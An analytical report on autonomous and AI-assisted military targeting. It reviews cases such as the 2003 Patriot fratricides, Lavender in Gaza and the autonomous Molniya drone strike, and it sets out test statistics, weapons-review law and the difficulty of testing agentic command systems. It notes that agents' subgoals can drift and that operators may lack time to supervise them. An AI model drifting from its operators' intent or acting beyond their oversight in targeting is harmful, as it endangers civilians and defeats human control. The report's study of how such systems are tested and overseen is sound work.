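In one series of clips, the Australian trainees were much less likely to decide correctly when the approaching person held a camera instead of a rifle. If the published figures come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that trainees viewing the clearer footage decided correctly about 93 percent of the time for the rifle and 29 percent for the camera. At that rate, most trainees would have shot a person holding a camera, whether or not the screen showed a label.

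Real cases also show that people make terrible errors without AI. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in a US Army Research Laboratory paper, mention the 2015 American air strike on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. US forces had mistaken the hospital for a Taliban target. Such cases can't provide an error rate, because nobody has counted the correct decisions made in similar conditions.

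The reply is therefore strong for identifying known kinds of object, where software could well be better than a tired or frightened person. For unfamiliar targets, the experiments offer no such comparison for either identification or effects. The aircraft task gave people a list of features to look for, and nobody tested them on an aircraft that the list didn't cover. None of the experiments measured how well people predict effects. An experienced operator who learned only that a drone was a new model might predict that jamming would work less often than the records suggest, since the opponent had a reason to change the design. An experimenter could measure whether operators make that adjustment, and by how much, without using live weapons.

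## Autonomous and AI-assisted targeting in war: the record

In a war, often nobody establishes afterwards what a targeted object was or why the system chose it, whereas in laboratory studies the experimenter knows the right answer for each picture that participants judge. Much of the public record comes from six cases between 2003 and 2026, ranging from an air-defence system without machine learning to a bombing campaign in which software helped staff work through targets.

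### Patriot batteries in 2003

The Patriot is a US air-defence system that tracks and classifies objects and, in automatic mode, fires at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side: a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

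In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published the results of its inquiry into the Tornado. The Patriot recognised missiles by hand-set criteria such as speed and flight path. Its designers had based the criteria for anti-radiation missiles on the many models in service worldwide, and the inquiry judged them much too broad for a war against Iraq. The Tornado met these criteria as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. The battery's crew received no signal identifying the aircraft as friendly, had about a minute to decide, and were allowed to fire in self-defence. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

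Friendly aircraft were the most common objects in that airspace, so the Tornado was not an unfamiliar target. But the criteria were based on missiles from around the world, which made them poorly suited to the crew's task of telling Iraq's missiles from the coalition's aircraft.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software recognised all nine missiles and mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms. Nearly a third of its missile warnings would then be wrong, even though it would be right about 99.99 percent of the flights.

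The board also found that the operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. This trust, a form of automation bias, makes some sense under a heavy missile attack, when nobody has time to check, but it was riskier in Iraq, where many friendly aircraft were flying. The Patriots did do their main job of intercepting missiles, and the board could confirm eight of the nine interceptions.

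### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that government forces used it in 2020 against Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The panel wrote that drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had "hunted down" convoys and soldiers, and that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. Several news outlets concluded that machines might have killed people on their own for the first time.

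The panel attributed no death to an autonomous attack. It named the Kargu-2 together with remotely piloted aircraft and other munitions that circle and wait for a target, without saying what each had hit. Its phrase "significant casualties" refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, though some coverage took it to mean his soldiers. The panel was investigating breaches of an arms embargo, and it used the passage to illustrate how imported weapons had changed the war. Its listed sources are confidential military contacts, UN reporting, think-tank papers, its own analysis and social media, none of which is a record of which mode the drones were in.

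Petra Rešlová's teaching case for the ICRC, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reprints an article from The Verge in which two analysts disagree about the passage. Zachary Kallenborn thinks it heavily implies that the drones used machine learning to choose targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepts that the Kargu-2 could work that way but says outsiders don't know whether it did. The manufacturer, STM, had advertised on-board machine learning for use against vehicles and people. After the UN report, STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021).

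The dispute may never be settled because, as Kallenborn points out, a Kargu-2 looks the same whether it is flying autonomously or under an operator's control. Without knowing the mode, nobody can use the case as evidence of how a recognition model treats an unfamiliar target.

### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli decision-support system that proposes people as targets. According to +972 Magazine, which interviewed six intelligence officers in 2024, Lavender gave most people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people. Its developers trained it on data about known members, such as their patterns of communication.

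A high score therefore meant that someone resembled known members, possibly for innocent reasons. The officers said the system sometimes marked police and civil-defence workers, relatives of militants, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a member.

The officers put the error rate at about 10 percent, based on a random sample of several hundred names that staff checked by hand. The staff agreed with the system on roughly nine in ten. If that rate held for the whole list, 3,700 people were on it by mistake. A sample of that size gives the average error rate to within about three percentage points but little information about any one group, and the rate for civil-defence workers could have been far higher. The staff were also checking the system against other intelligence, which can be wrong. The length of the list depended on the cut-off score that officers chose, so an error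 rate measured at one cut-off doesn't apply at another.

One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man. Responsible Statecraft's opinion article *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* cites the magazine's reporting that targets were approved within seconds, and says officers could accept up to twenty civilian deaths for each junior operative. It calls Israel's use of Lavender the best documented case of its kind. But most of that documentation is anonymous testimony, and no model or log has become public.

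The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. In its general account, summarised by Outlook India (2026), human analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike. Both accounts could be partly true, since an officer could approve a name after 20 seconds. They conflict on whether analysts made their own judgements or adopted the software's output. A record of how often analysts rejected names from the software would help to settle that.

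### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the founder of a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist about a test on the front line near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then searched an assigned area by themselves and attacked whatever their software recognised, according to the Ukrainian news site Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*. Operators could not see video or intervene. Kokhanovskyy said that "everything it sees will be killed", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

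Piloted drones sent to the area afterwards found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". There is no recording of the attack. The inspection found only about three targets, so it is unclear what happened to most of the ten drones. Several may have hit the same target, and others may have missed or hit something the inspection overlooked. Artillery and piloted drones also hit that part of the front, so some of the damage might not have come from the test.

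Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) traces the claim to Kokhanovskyy alone. Most reports date the test to mid-2024, but Главком also places it during Ukraine's counter-offensive, which took place in 2023. Kokhanovskyy had some reason to play the story down, since the defence ministry prohibits full autonomy in the last stage of an attack, but he also makes drones and may benefit from reports that they work well.

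Here the commander avoided most of the recognition problem by choosing a place where anyone present was probably a Russian soldier. That judgement applied to the area as a whole, and the software had no reported way to recognise someone who should not be attacked, such as a medic, a prisoner or a soldier trying to surrender. If the drones did recognise all three targets correctly, that is weak evidence of accuracy, because a system that is wrong 63 percent of the time would still get three in a row right about once in twenty attempts.

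### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported in August that the drone had been flying without a human operator. Meduza's summary, *NYT* (2026), says the investigation relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined this wreck and those of similar drones. Their findings each support a different part of the conclusion.

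| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antennas for an operator, and no radio signals from the group of about six drones | Nobody was steering or watching through the cameras | Whether the drone chose a target or flew to a fixed point, as many cruise missiles do |
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer costing a few hundred dollars | Image recognition could run on board | Which programs were running |
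| Unencrypted terrain images in its memory | The drone could navigate by comparing them with the view below | How it chose the object to attack |
| Code listing kinds of object to recognise and attack | The drone could select a target itself | Whether it had done so before it exploded |

Together, the findings are strong evidence that these drones could choose their own targets. The newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, but its reporters photographed the computers inside two similar drones. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the computers were its product, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. No independent laboratory had publicly confirmed the chip's identity when TechRadar covered the rumours earlier in *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using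 the Nvidia Jetson Orin*. Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drone was autonomous.

The investigators believe that people directed the drone to the petrol station, where it was meant to identify propane tanks. It never reached the tanks because it failed to get round a nearby building. If that is right, a navigation error caused the deaths, and they are not evidence of how well the model recognised tanks. The building might have been missing from the stored images, which would make this an error in unfamiliar surroundings, but the published findings don't establish whether the building was missing.

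If a drone had reached the tanks, it might also have killed people. A label such as "propane tank" doesn't indicate who is standing nearby. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer who wants a treaty on such weapons, makes the related point in *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (2026) that developers train a model on what a category looks like and never show it the actual object it will attack. Every target of such a drone is therefore at least a new example of a known type.

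Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. Her earlier study, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), infers from battlefield behaviour that another Russian drone, the V2U, selects targets independently. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in July that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in occupied Crimea that choose their own targets, with no deaths reported so far.

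### The campaign against Iran

Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran, is the largest of these cases and has the least public detail. According to Responsible Statecraft, US Central Command said it had struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and credited AI-assisted systems for the pace. Small Wars Journal describes a US approach in which software may help detect, identify and rank targets, but a person decides whether to attack.

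A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Responsible Statecraft concludes that people could not have verified them all. The figure alone doesn't prove that, because staff work in parallel and can prepare target files long before a war. If each file needed two hours of checking, 250 people working eight-hour shifts could check 1,000 in a day. But a file checked months earlier may be out of date by the time of the strike, and targets found during the campaign can't be checked before the war. The command's total doesn't separate targets prepared in advance from those found during the campaign.

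The total also leaves out how many targets the software proposed, how many of its proposals people rejected, and how many were wrong. An error could come from an old database entry, a misread image, a mistaken officer or a weapon that missed. To determine whether the AI was at fault, investigators would need its original recommendation and a record of what the reviewers changed. Without those, the campaign is evidence that AI can help a large force attack quickly, but it provides almost no evidence of the AI's accuracy on unfamiliar targets.

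### Why battlefield evidence is thin

An investigator can learn from a strike how well a model generalises only by knowing what data it trained on, what the object was, what the model predicted and what happened. None of the six cases provides all of this. Armed forces keep training data and predictions secret, and a drone without a data link may leave no record of its predictions. According to Small Wars Journal, such weapons may produce few operator logs or video feeds, which also makes violations easier to deny. The Zaporizhzhia investigators learned as much as they did partly because the Russians had not encrypted the computer.

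Damage assessment is also limited, because a piloted drone that arrives later can photograph a burnt truck but can't show what the truck was doing when the weapon selected it, or whether it was already a wreck. There is even less evidence about effect models, since no one has published a predicted effect alongside the observed one in any of these cases. Even a perfect investigation of the Zaporizhzhia drone would mostly test recognition and navigation.

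Public cases also overrepresent errors. A drone that kills civilians in a city leaves witnesses, wreckage and a police investigation, while one that correctly hits a truck in a field usually makes no news. Suppose 50 of 1,000 autonomous strikes hit the wrong object, and the public learns of half the errors but only 1 in 100 of the correct strikes. The public record would then contain 25 errors and about 10 correct strikes, an apparent error rate of around 70 percent when the true rate is 5 percent.

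Selective reporting can also make error rates look too low. If the public heard only from manufacturers, and they reported one in ten successes and one in a hundred failures, the apparent error rate would be about half a percent. The account of the Bakhmut test came from a manufacturer. Errors may never become public if they happen in empty countryside, or against enemy soldiers who can't tell an autonomous drone from a piloted one.

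Official figures rarely solve this, because they tend to include hits but not attempts. Ukraine's defence ministry says that hits by AI-guided drones have risen tenfold this year, according to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, but it did not give the number of launches. If, for example, hits rose from 100 to 1,000 while launches rose from 200 to 5,000, the hit rate would have fallen from 50 to 20 percent. In the strikes the ministry counted, a person had decided to use the AI.

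The best indirect evidence of how targeting models perform in unfamiliar conditions may be how much work soldiers do to prepare them. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning still needed operators to identify targets, or to modify and train the model for new or complex environments. This is consistent with the repeated retraining of Project Maven. However, the report describes practice without giving error rates, and the technology has advanced in the year and a half since.

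### The military case for autonomy

Armed forces accept these uncertainties largely because of jamming. An operator who loses the radio link to a drone usually loses the drone, and both sides in Ukraine jam heavily. A drone with software that recognises targets can keep operating when the link fails. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) lists electronic warfare as one of the main drivers of autonomy, and analysts interviewed for the article add range and speed. A drone far from its operator may have to react within fractions of a second.

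On this view, a drone that finds its own targets should be compared with a piloted drone that fails to arrive, not with a perfect human operator. Suppose jamming brings down 60 of 100 piloted drones before they reach the target area, and 30 of the remaining 40 hit what their operators chose. If 100 drones that find their own targets hit 50 military targets and 5 other objects, the commander gains 20 hits but also makes 5 wrong strikes. Those 5 objects might be wrecked vehicles in an empty trench line or buses in a city. If the estimate of 5 comes from tests on familiar vehicles, it will be too low when the enemy or the surroundings change.

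Much of the benefit is available with less autonomy. Both armies already use drones at scale that lock onto a target for the last stretch of flight after an operator picks it on the video. A person has therefore looked at that particular object, and jamming near it no longer matters. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect, though the cable limits their range. Full autonomy adds most where neither method works, such as deep behind the front or where jamming begins before the target comes into view.

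Ukraine's defence ministry tested lock-on guidance from seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and strike it without the pilot touching the controls. Two hits in three attempts counted as a pass, and six companies passed. The result is encouraging, but the test was lenient, since a drone that hits half the time would pass half the time. The test covered one kind of target, and the ministry says that a person still decides when to use the AI.

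Speed is the older argument for autonomy, and it is hard to answer in missile defence. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and a ship's gun often has to fire sooner than that. Some air-defence designs still have a person choose the target first. Outlook India describes new Ukrainian interceptor drones that guide themselves to incoming attack drones after an operator has selected the target and ordered the engagement. This works because the attack drones fly slowly enough for the operator to look first.

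Officials also cite competition. UK defence officials are considering dropping the requirement that people always choose the targets, and one told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", as quoted in Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). That explains the pressure to match an opponent's speed, but it isn't evidence that faster weapons hit the right targets.

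Soldiers and researchers also have military reasons for caution. According to Semafor, a senior US special operations officer urged caution so that AI applies force only where its users intend. One of UNN's interviewees gave the example of a drone that flies 200 kilometres by itself, has a system error on the way and endangers friendly forces or civilians. The British researcher Anthony King, commenting on the Bakhmut test, thought human control was still the more effective way to fight. Ukrainian officials may come to disagree, since Kokhanovskyy said they were already talking to defence companies about relaxing the ban.

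## What testing before use can establish

A ministry would want evidence that the weapons attack the right targets before lifting a ban like Ukraine's, and the battlefield record rarely provides that evidence. Tests can, because testers choose the targets and know what each one is. But testers can only use targets they have, and an opponent may field others later.

### A clean run of 300 trials

Suppose a weapon goes through 300 trials without a mistake. Its failure rate need not be zero, since a weapon that fails once in a thousand attempts would have a clean run about three times in four. To find a limit, statisticians ask how high the failure rate could be before a clean run becomes implausible. If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failures is

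(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If a weapon has a probability *p* of failing each independent trial, its chance of completing 300 trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^300. This equals 0.05 when *p* is about 0.01. A weapon with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of completing all 300 without a failure, so 1 percent is the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate. When no trial fails, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately this bound. Lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

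The bound holds only for the mix of targets that the testers sampled. If they draw at random from real encounters, a target type that makes up 1 percent of those encounters has a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of being missing from all 300 trials. A type that makes up 0.3 percent has a 41 percent chance. The bound can still hold when the trials miss that rarer type, because a weapon that always fails on 0.3 percent of targets can still have an overall failure rate well under 1 percent. But if the opponent then buys more of that type until it makes up 30 percent of encounters, the weapon will fail at least 30 percent of the time.

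A type that makes up 1 percent of encounters will appear about three times in 300 trials, and three successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63 percent. Establishing a failure rate of at most 1 percent separately for each of ten types would take 300 trials per type, or 3,000 in all.

Repeated trials on the same object provide less evidence than the same number of trials on different objects. Suppose the 300 trials were 30 runs against each of ten vehicles, and the weapon either handles a given vehicle every time or never does. The testers then have only ten independent observations, and up to 26 percent of vehicles could still defeat the weapon. No number of trials can directly show how the weapon will perform against a type of vehicle that doesn't exist yet.

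### What each test design measures

Testers have other options besides random sampling, and these support different conclusions.

| Test design | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling from expected encounters | The average failure rate for that mix | Rare types and later changes in the mix |
| Target types held out of training | Performance on types the model has never seen | Types unlike any of those held out |
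| Adversarial testing | A skilled team found no failure with the time and money it had | How often failures occur, and what a better team would find |
| Simulation checked against live trials | Performance in many more situations than live trials can cover | Situations where nobody has checked the simulator |
| Monitoring after deployment | Performance on the real mix as it changes | Failures that nobody sees |

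Only a test that withholds some target types from training is designed to measure how well a model generalises to new types. A random sample consists mostly of types from the training data, so a model that has memorised them can get an excellent score. Other tests measure generalisation only when their targets happen to be absent from the training data.

Suppose developers have data on 20 types of drone. Testers can leave out one type at a time, as Gelman did with the counties, and compare the predictions of a model trained on the other 19 with the results for the omitted type. Say the model predicts that jamming will stop the omitted type 72 percent of the time, but it works in only 6 of 20 attempts. If the prediction were right, a result this poor would occur less than once in 5,000 tests, so 20 attempts are enough to expose the error. If the training data had included that type, the model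 could have learned the low rate and passed the test.

The correct output of a recognition model depends on what the commander may authorise. If the authorised class is "armoured vehicles", the model should recognise an armoured vehicle that was held out of training as one. If the class is a single vehicle type, the model should not attack anything else.

Precision depends on the number of target types tested. If the model does acceptably on all 20, it could still do badly on up to 14 percent of new types, and further trials on the same 20 would not lower that figure. Lowering it to 5 percent would take acceptable results on all of 59 types. The bound holds only if new types resemble random draws from the same population, and a vehicle that an opponent has designed to defeat the model does not.

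Developers normally train the final model on all the data, so repeated hold-out tests evaluate the training method rather than the model that enters service. To test the finished model, testers can keep a few target types secret from the developers and try the model on them. This works only once, because those types are no longer unfamiliar after the developers have seen the results and adjusted the model.

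Adversarial testing finds some weaknesses that testing on held-out types misses. A separate team tries to make the system fail, for instance with decoys, camouflage or altered equipment. A single failure proves that a weakness exists, but the share of attempts that cause a failure does not predict the failure rate in use, because the team deliberately seeks out conditions that make the system fail.

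Simulation makes it practical to test very large numbers of engagements. A million simulated engagements without a failure would put an upper bound of three in a million on the failure rate, but only in the simulator. Live trials on several known target types can show whether the simulator matches reality for those types. For a new type, someone still has to enter its properties, and a wrong guess about them will affect the result. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the UN expert group from a campaign for a treaty, argues that realistic simulations can only indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave and cannot reliably test more complex ones. If this means such tests are useless, it is too strong, since a simulator can expose some of a complex system's failures even though it can't rule out others.

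Of these designs, only monitoring can catch a target type nobody anticipated, but it depends on someone learning the outcomes of engagements. If a new type makes up 5 percent of engagements and the weapon always fails on it, there is a 92 percent chance of at least one such failure in 50 engagements. If damage assessment establishes the outcome of only one engagement in five, the chance that anyone sees a failure falls to about 40 percent.

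Monitoring is also a weak point in current practice. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO asked officials working on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets, about the Pentagon's 2021 guidelines. For three of the ten projects, officials didn't know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the sample was small, covering ten of more than 300 projects.

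### Weapons reviews and Directive 3000.09

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. This is called a weapons review. The article does not specify how to test a weapon or require states to publish their findings. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own policy.

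Reviewers of an ordinary shell can largely assume that a person will choose the target. With a learned targeting model, they also have to ask which objects will trigger an attack, and their main evidence is test results. Tests can show that a weapon distinguishes tanks from buses only for the range of tanks and buses tested. States also have to decide whether a retrained model counts as a new weapon.

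The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, calls for a legal review when a military service intends to acquire or modify an autonomous weapon. Most such weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions include operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms or staffed bases against sudden attacks and engage only equipment, such as incoming missiles. These weapons still require testing.

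The testing rules apply however the Pentagon buys the weapon. Testers must use realistic conditions, assume an adversary who adapts, and look for unanticipated behaviour. They must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data. If the system changes after the first operational tests, it must be tested again to make sure critical safety features still work. The military service that owns the weapon must monitor whether changes in the weapon's design or surroundings require more tests.

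A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, intended targets or expected countermeasures change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Suppose officials approve a weapon for use against "armoured vehicles" and the opponent then introduces a new type. The algorithm and the intended target class are unchanged, so this requirement may not apply. The monitoring rule might apply if someone notices the new vehicle and judges that it matters.

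The directive does not require tests on held-out target types. The requirement for rapid reprogramming partly makes up for this by preparing developers to correct unexpected behaviour quickly, but the weapon may meet the new type several times before they do. The directive also sets no maximum failure rate. It calls for reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" and adds that this doesn't mean minimising risk by never engaging targets. When there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for keeping that option.

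These clauses date from January 2023. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year, to keep pace with AI. The deadline fell in early September, so the 2023 wording may already be out of date. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the danger that US weapons pose to US troops.

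Under a Pentagon memorandum on defences against drones, described in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the services will not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the information they need. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the Pentagon reissued the guidance in November as a "corrected copy".

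Avoiding duplicate reviews is sensible when conditions are the same, and slow approval can leave a base undefended. But an opponent's new drone changes neither the defending system nor its configuration, so officials will review the system again only if they interpret "material change" to include the drone.

### The Pentagon's independent test office

Under the 2023 directive, the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, evaluates whether weapons on its oversight list have met the testing standards. It also directs the collection of data after the first operational tests.

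In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff. The unit-by-unit figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts that month, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. A letter from members of Congress, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), cites the same audit for a drop from 126 posts to 30, so the two starting figures probably count different sets of posts. The cut was about two-thirds by the first count and about three-quarters by the second.

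The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. The lawmakers quote GAO findings that the remaining staff took on more programmes, including some in fields they didn't know. For about two months, staff also lacked access to the central store of test data, which a contractor managed. As of February 2026, the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast track for new weapons. The GAO warned that the services might be using these tracks to avoid operational and live-fire testing.

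Programmes that are not on the list must still meet the directive's testing rules, but the service that wants the weapon does more of the judging. Target types held out of training are most useful for testing when someone other than the developer chooses them.

The Pentagon says the cuts will save money, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes and reduced oversight. In March 2026, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) stated that the office had continued to ensure adequate testing. The lawmakers write that by the end of July the department had removed all the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, which makes DOT&E's claim harder for outsiders to check.

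The unit that promotes the Pentagon's responsible-AI guidelines is also short-staffed, with three of its ten authorised posts filled in February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Fewer people can now ask which target types a test left out, though none of this shows that a particular weapon is unsafe.

### Command systems built from AI agents

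Testing becomes harder when software plans and acts over many steps. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Two months later, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether established testing can justify confidence in such systems in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices, identified eight assumptions behind them, and argued that AI agents weaken all eight.

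| Assumption | What established testing takes for granted | How AI agents weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | Testers can sort behaviour into classes and try an example of each | Agents put together their own sequences of actions |
| Known inputs | Testers can specify in advance what the system will receive | Agents choose what to look up while running |
| Fixed connections | Developers settle which tools and platforms the system uses before deployment | New tools and agents can join later |
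| Repeatable behaviour | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Small early differences carry through later steps |
| Current evidence | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Stored memory changes behaviour without a new software version |
| Stable objective | The goal stays the same from test design to use | Agents set subgoals, which can drift from the original intent |
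| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents respond to output that other agents generate on the spot |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time and authority to step in | Opacity, speed and delegation leave less understanding and time |

An example in the paper shows how sorting behaviour into classes can fail. A planning system proposes moving two units, a maintenance unit and a unit that is screening the main force an hour before an attack. A tester who treats both moves as "unit reassignments" might test only the maintenance unit's move, which is harmless.

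Richard and colleagues think that, if the methods mature, testers could still establish a narrower claim: that an agent is trustworthy for one limited role in stated conditions. Testers could judge each step the agent takes as well as its final answer, and measure how much its results vary between identical runs. Software could also check high-consequence actions against explicit rules before the agent carries them out. Some evidence can come only from use, so the paper proposes setting conditions under which test results expire and making a named party responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

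According to the paper, the documented record cannot support a broad assurance about the whole system. Ordinary variation between runs is a particular obstacle for combinations of agents, since seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than that variation. The paper does not assess how well people can supervise the system, because that would require experiments on people and a stable performance baseline for comparison.

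Its conclusions come from reasoning about how agents work, without new experiments, and classified test programmes may have solved some of the problems. It also excludes older, narrower machine learning, which includes many recognition models. A frozen recogniser with ten possible labels avoids several of the problems because it has no memory and calls no tools. But its test results can still go out of date, even if the software stays the same, because the opponent can change the targets.

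### Approval for listed targets only

The narrow claims that Richard and colleagues consider recoverable suggest a strict rule that a system should be approved only for the target types and conditions in which it has passed tests. Driverless-car companies do something similar. They declare the roads, weather and speeds a car is designed for, then draw test scenarios from that range. Richard and colleagues warn that this method may transfer poorly to war, where an opponent tries to create conditions outside the declared range.

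Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, apply the same principle to decision-support systems. They argue that states should have to prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law. The tests would have to go beyond a model's scores on fixed benchmarks to include the operators, the command structure and the pace at which recommendations arrive.

Ray Ramos, a former US Ranger platoon leader, thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean but not in close combat on the ground. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes how he authorised fire on the wrong location in Afghanistan in 2009, wounding two of his own men, although radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team had all pointed the same way. He concludes that AI might have flagged contradictions in that information, but that a person should still decide. The incident also supports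 the opposing view, since an experienced person with good information made the kind of error that critics fear from machines.

Defenders of broader approval can reply that armies do not recertify tank crews each time the enemy introduces a new vehicle. Armies expect crews to use general knowledge, and they accept that crews will sometimes make mistakes. A weapon that may attack only listed types would be useless against new equipment until testers had obtained an example, which could take too long in wartime. An opponent who learned of the list could escape attack by altering a vehicle's appearance.

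The comparison with crews is reasonable, but a crew can act on a one-line warning that a new vehicle looks like an old one and has different armour. A recognition model usually needs new data. But no one has shown that crews handle new types better than software does. Testers could find out by giving both the same held-out types, information and time to decide.

A list of permitted target types is also weaker protection than it appears, because the weapon applies it through its own recognition model. If the model labels an unlisted vehicle as a listed one, the software will treat the attack as permitted. Certification for ten types therefore still requires tests on objects outside the ten, including civilian ones.

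The drawbacks of a strict list, like those of abstaining, are smaller if the weapon can refer an unlisted object to an operator who has time to look. They are also smaller if approval expands in stages. Thirty trials on a captured example without a failure would put the upper bound on the failure rate for that type at about 10 percent. That rate might be acceptable against a missile over open sea and far too high against a vehicle on a road that civilians use.

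## What law and state policy say about human control

International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, places duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks. No treaty sets a maximum failure rate for weapons. The central rules are in Additional Protocol I, the treaty that also requires weapons reviews. The United States is not a party to it but accepts the basic rules as customary law, which binds all states. The same duties apply whether an officer picks a target unaided, approves one that software proposed, or activates a weapon that will find its own targets.

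### The rules for a particular attack

The rule of distinction allows attackers to direct force only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite advantage at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, and a bus qualifies by its use while it is carrying troops.

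Whether the law allows an attack on a tank depends mostly on whether the object really is a tank, and a recognition model's average accuracy is relevant evidence of that. But some vehicles of a given type can be protected. The Stryker armoured vehicles in the reliability study include a medical evacuation version on the same chassis as the infantry carrier, and the law protects vehicles that serve only medical purposes. Belonging to an enemy force is even weaker evidence that a person may be attacked, because wounded and surrendering soldiers are protected although they still wear the uniform. In WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, worries that autonomous weapons will miss the contextual signals that distinguish these soldiers from those still fighting.

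If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the protocol requires attackers to presume that they are. A similar presumption covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. When the United Kingdom joined, it declared that the presumption about people applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. No treaty sets a numerical threshold for doubt.

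A designer could approximate the legal presumption that a doubtful target is civilian by making the weapon hold its fire when the model's confidence is below a cut-off, such as 95 percent. This works only if the model's confidence is low when the target is doubtful, and a standard recognition model may give a high score to an object outside all its categories. The cut-off would then not stop the weapon from firing, and if the weapon had no link to an operator, no person could question the identification.

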